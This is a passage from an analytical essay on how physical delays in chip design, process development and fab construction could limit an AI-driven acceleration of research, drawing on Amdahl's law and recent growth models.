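*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) bases the six orders of magnitude on energy efficiency. It starts from Landauer's limit, the least energy a conventional computer must use to erase one bit of information. At that limit, a joule could erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. The paper assumes that a simple calculation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, so a joule could power 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations. Current chips perform about 10¹³ per joule, which leaves room for a 3-million-fold improvement, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

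Only about two of those orders of magnitude, a 200-fold improvement, are possible with the current approach to chipmaking. The rest would need devices that work differently, and probably new materials and machines to make them. Most of the potential improvement in this loop therefore depends on the kind of development that has been slowest.

### Designs, processes, machines and fabs

The paper uses one set of delays for the whole chip-technology loop, but the loop includes new chip designs, manufacturing processes and machines, which reach customers at very different speeds.

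**Better designs on an existing process** are the fastest kind of chip progress. The fab needs new masks but no new recipes, and Davidson and colleagues say printing can begin within weeks. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) gives the length of a tape-out cycle (a tape-out is the handover of a finished design to the fab) as 3–4 months at 12 nm and 6–9 months at 3 nm. It cites estimates that moving from 12 nm to 3 nm speeds up transformers, the usual type of AI model, by at most 2.9 times, less than the eightfold gain chipmakers once expected from three generations. By contrast, a specialised 12 nm chip can outperform a general-purpose 7 nm chip by 2.5 times at running models and 2.2 times at training them.

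This suggests that AI could improve chips considerably without a new process. But designers have already made many AI chips more specialised, so some of that gain is no longer available. They could also gain from both specialisation and the newer process by building a specialised chip on that process.

The new chips also have to replace or outnumber the old ones. Davidson and colleagues infer that fabs need about a year to print as many chips as already exist, because NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months. Suppose 100 chips are in use and fabs print another 100 in a year, using a new design that is twice as fast. Together, the old and new chips do as much work as 300 old chips, compared with 200 if the fabs had kept the old design. Doubling chip speed therefore raises total computing by only 50% after a year. A company could benefit sooner by reserving the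 new chips for its largest training run.

**New processes on existing machines** need the repeated learning cycles described earlier. TSMC expects A14 to take about four years from baseline work to volume production. "Months" applies only to the last stage, when a fab adopts a process that already works.

New machines take longer still. ASML needed more than ten years to develop its High-NA scanners, and building and installing a scanner that has already been developed takes about 18 to 30 months on the earlier estimates. The Forethought paper says in an appendix that ASML's research takes effect more slowly than chip design, because the machines have to be built and fitted into fabs. A reader objected publicly that improvements to ASML's machines must take longer than months, since they often need new fabs, and the authors agreed.

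The chip-production loop includes building new fabs. TSMC's recent fabs took 27 to 43 months from the start of construction to volume production, so the paper's estimate of "years" is accurate.

### Can fast progress shorten the slow steps?

Davidson and colleagues argue that the slowest step need not set the pace, because AI will automate the parts with the shortest delays first and the resulting progress will then shorten the longer ones. For example, a software explosion might produce AI that knows how to build fabs faster. They add that some slow work, such as basic materials science, contributes only a small part of the progress.

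The first argument is plausible, because several of the delays in earlier sections come from queues, poor planning or shortages of skilled workers. But the remedies often take a long time to put in place. For example, Rapidus can't make its 50-day wafers just by rearranging a conventional fab, because it needs different machines. The second argument is weaker for chips than it sounds, because the paper names ASML's research as one of the larger drivers of chip technology, and that research is slow.

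Three scenarios reflect this uncertainty. In the gradual one, software and chip research are not enough to accelerate AI progress without chip production. Because of the delays, progress starts at about the pace of 2020–24 and becomes extremely fast only later. In the bumpy one, a software explosion produces a gain of about a thousandfold and then slows, and the chip feedback loops start slowly afterwards. In the rapid one, software improves by a factor of a million or more within months, and the resulting AI cuts the delays in chipmaking before software progress runs out. Only the rapid scenario requires those delays to shrink almost immediately.

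### Returns to intelligence and Amdahl's law

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a broader argument about such delays in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force, where hiring more pilots doesn't help much if there are no more planes. He lists several things that could limit the value of intelligence in this way, including missing data, unpredictable systems, human rules, physical laws and the speed of the outside world. Experiments on cells, materials and hardware take a certain time, and many must be done in sequence, so a large project may have an "irreducible minimum" duration that more intelligence can't shorten.

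He still expects intelligence to find ways around many limits over time, for instance by replacing an animal experiment with one in a dish. In biology, he thinks more talented researchers could make major discoveries at ten times the current rate or more. One reason is that the same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests they come from skill rather than long searches. He also argues that many could have been made years earlier and that most don't depend on each other. Chip process development fits this argument less well because many fixes within one node depend on the result of the previous one, although separate teams can still work on different materials or transistor designs at once.

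Amdahl's law puts a number on the limit. It comes from computing, where it shows how much faster a program runs if only part of it speeds up. If a fraction f of the work becomes S times faster, the whole job speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

This is the reciprocal of the formula Wang used in the opening section, applied to one accelerated stage. As S grows, the speed-up approaches a limit of 1/(1 − f). Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the law to science. If AI does 40% of the work 90 times faster, the whole job gets about 1.65 times faster, and even infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 1.67.

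Duraisamy calls this analysis simplistic because it assumes that the bottlenecks stay the same. The economist Benjamin Jones uses a more flexible model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. In his model, the speed-up depends on the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Amdahl's law is the case with the strongest bottlenecks, where extra work on one task can't make up for slow work on another. In chipmaking, extra simulation can sometimes replace a test wafer, so the bottleneck is a little weaker than the law assumes.

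### An illustrative schedule

Suppose a new process needs 12 serial rounds, each with 120 days of wafer time and 20 days of measurement, analysis and decisions. Development then takes 12 × 140 = 1,680 days, or about four and a half years. The table adds one improvement at a time:

| | Wafer time per round | Analysis per round | Rounds | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 120 days | 20 days | 12 | 1,680 days | 1 |
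| Faster analysis | 120 | 2 | 12 | 1,464 | 1.15 |
| Also 50-day wafers | 50 | 2 | 12 | 624 | 2.7 |
| Also 15-day wafers | 15 | 2 | 12 | 204 | 8.2 |
| Also half the rounds | 15 | 2 | 6 | 102 | 16 |

Faster analysis alone helps very little. It affects 20 of every 140 days, so Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to 1.17 times even if the analysis takes no time. The next two improvements help much more, but they come mostly from spare machines, priority for test lots and new equipment. AI can plan these changes, but somebody has to buy and install the equipment.

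Halving the number of rounds doubles the speed of development, however long wafers take to process. The limit on how much a single round can be sped up doesn't apply here, but nobody has shown how many rounds AI could remove from a full process.

All the inputs are assumptions, some better supported than others. Twelve rounds is in the middle of the earlier estimate for a current node. The 120 and 50 days are Koike's figures for ordinary and hot lots on a conventional line. No company has demonstrated 15 days for a full 2 nm chip. The 20 days of analysis is a round number, and cutting it to two days requires faults to show up early and measuring machines to be available.

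The original schedule may also be too slow a baseline, because development teams often use hot lots already. With 50-day wafers, it takes 840 days, so faster analysis gives a speed-up of 1.35, and all the improvements together give 8.2 instead of 16. The schedule also leaves out reliability qualification. If the six-week stress test starts only after the last round, the longest and shortest schedules become 1,722 and 144 days, and the largest speed-up falls from 16 to 12, because a fixed delay takes up a larger share of a shorter schedule.

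The schedule can also test Forethought's argument that progress will shorten the slow steps. Suppose that on the first day of the project, AI designs a fab that processes wafers in 15 days, and that building it takes 27 months, or about 820 days, as in Tainan. Meanwhile, the engineers use the old line with two-day analysis. They finish six rounds in 732 days and are partway through the seventh when the new fab opens. If they finish that round on the old line and run the remaining five on the new one, the project takes about 939 days.

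That is 1.8 times faster than the starting point, compared with 8.2 times if the fab had existed from the beginning. This estimate is generous, because engineers would also have to transfer the unfinished process and match the new machines to the old ones. The next project would get the full benefit. Forethought could be right that AI eventually removes much of the delay, even if the first generation of chips after the breakthrough still takes years.

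### More researchers or shorter rounds?

An AI company could run millions of copies of an AI researcher, and the Forethought estimate of r assumes that this extra labour would be useful. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that most growth models assume this too readily. Two teams that do the same research produce little more than one, so extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful pieces and combine the results.

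His example is a factory that makes robots. However many engineers join the team, its productivity will not double within ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator would let them test many ideas at once. Trammell, who is head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, calls such tools parallelization technology and describes three cases:

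- The tools improve at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows. Progress then accelerates as the usual models predict.
- The tools improve more slowly than that, but faster than the technology under study. Progress still accelerates, but later.
- The tools improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

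Trammell says that hardly anyone has studied which case applies to AI research, but he still thinks automation will probably cause an explosion of some kind. For chip processes, the equivalent tools are process simulators, single-wafer machines and larger development lines. Simulators are weakest for new chemistry, as the section on etch recipes showed, and the other tools are physical equipment. So the slower cases seem more likely for new processes than for chip designs, which engineers can test largely in software.

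In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026), a philosopher at Oxford, studies generation time, the time needed to go once around a feedback loop. Many models describe progress as a smooth curve and can produce a singularity, a point where capability becomes infinite at a particular date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally, and he shows that it cannot happen if progress comes in separate steps that each take at least some fixed minimum time. Only a finite number of steps then fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however large the steps are.

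He illustrates this with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI does the research that makes chips faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year and the third takes six months, and the total time for all the doublings never passes four years.

If instead no doubling can take less than six months, which is a little less than the 204 days for twelve rounds with 15-day wafers, chips are 16 times faster after four years and each further doubling takes six months. If energy efficiency improved at the same rate, the six orders of magnitude that Forethought allows for chip technology, or about 20 doublings, would take 12 years. A hundredfold gain would take a little over five years.

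This is still extremely fast by the industry's standards. Growth could also speed up despite the six-month minimum if each generation brought a larger improvement than the last. If every generation were four times better than the one before, and all but the first took six months, ten generations would cover the same 20 doublings in six and a half years. So a minimum cycle time rules out a singularity in this model but still allows a very large change within a decade.

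### Arguments that the delays matter less

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect fast progress despite the delays. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, they model research in several sectors that help one another, with economic growth paying for more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors produce a singularity within six years. They report that bottlenecks don't change this result if automation advances fast enough.

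This answers the objection that AI will be unable to do some tasks, because that bottleneck weakens as AI learns them. It is less convincing about waiting, because even if AI performs every task in a fab, a wafer lot still needs its raw process time and a 1,000-hour stress test still takes 1,000 hours.

The other argument is that AI may not need new chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software because developers can use an improved model almost immediately, while better hardware usually has to wait for "years-long manufacturing and construction cycles". The paper has more than 20 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its co-author Tom Davidson also worked on the Forethought papers and the simulation, so these works don't independently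 support one another.

For software, Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress. That is less than a third of the 1,680 days in the illustrative schedule. AI systems could therefore become much more capable before a single new process reached production, as in Forethought's rapid scenario.

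They name several things that might prevent this, including a shortage of chips for experiments. If experiments need more computing as AI models grow, a fixed stock of chips could hold back software progress, and the delays in chipmaking would matter again. They think the evidence on this is mixed. They also warn that growth models may not hold when the amount of research labour becomes enormous, because "some problems must be solved in sequence". Researchers have tested such models only against growth of a few per cent a year.

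There is little evidence on how much time-intensive steps would slow progress. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence for AI research, where such steps include training runs of three months or more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), another study of AI that improves AI, does not treat software, hardware and data research separately, leaving that to future work. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making AI companies report how much training runs and experiments delay their progress. For chip processes, the equivalent figures would be cycle times and the number of learning cycles per node, and TSMC's public reports give neither.
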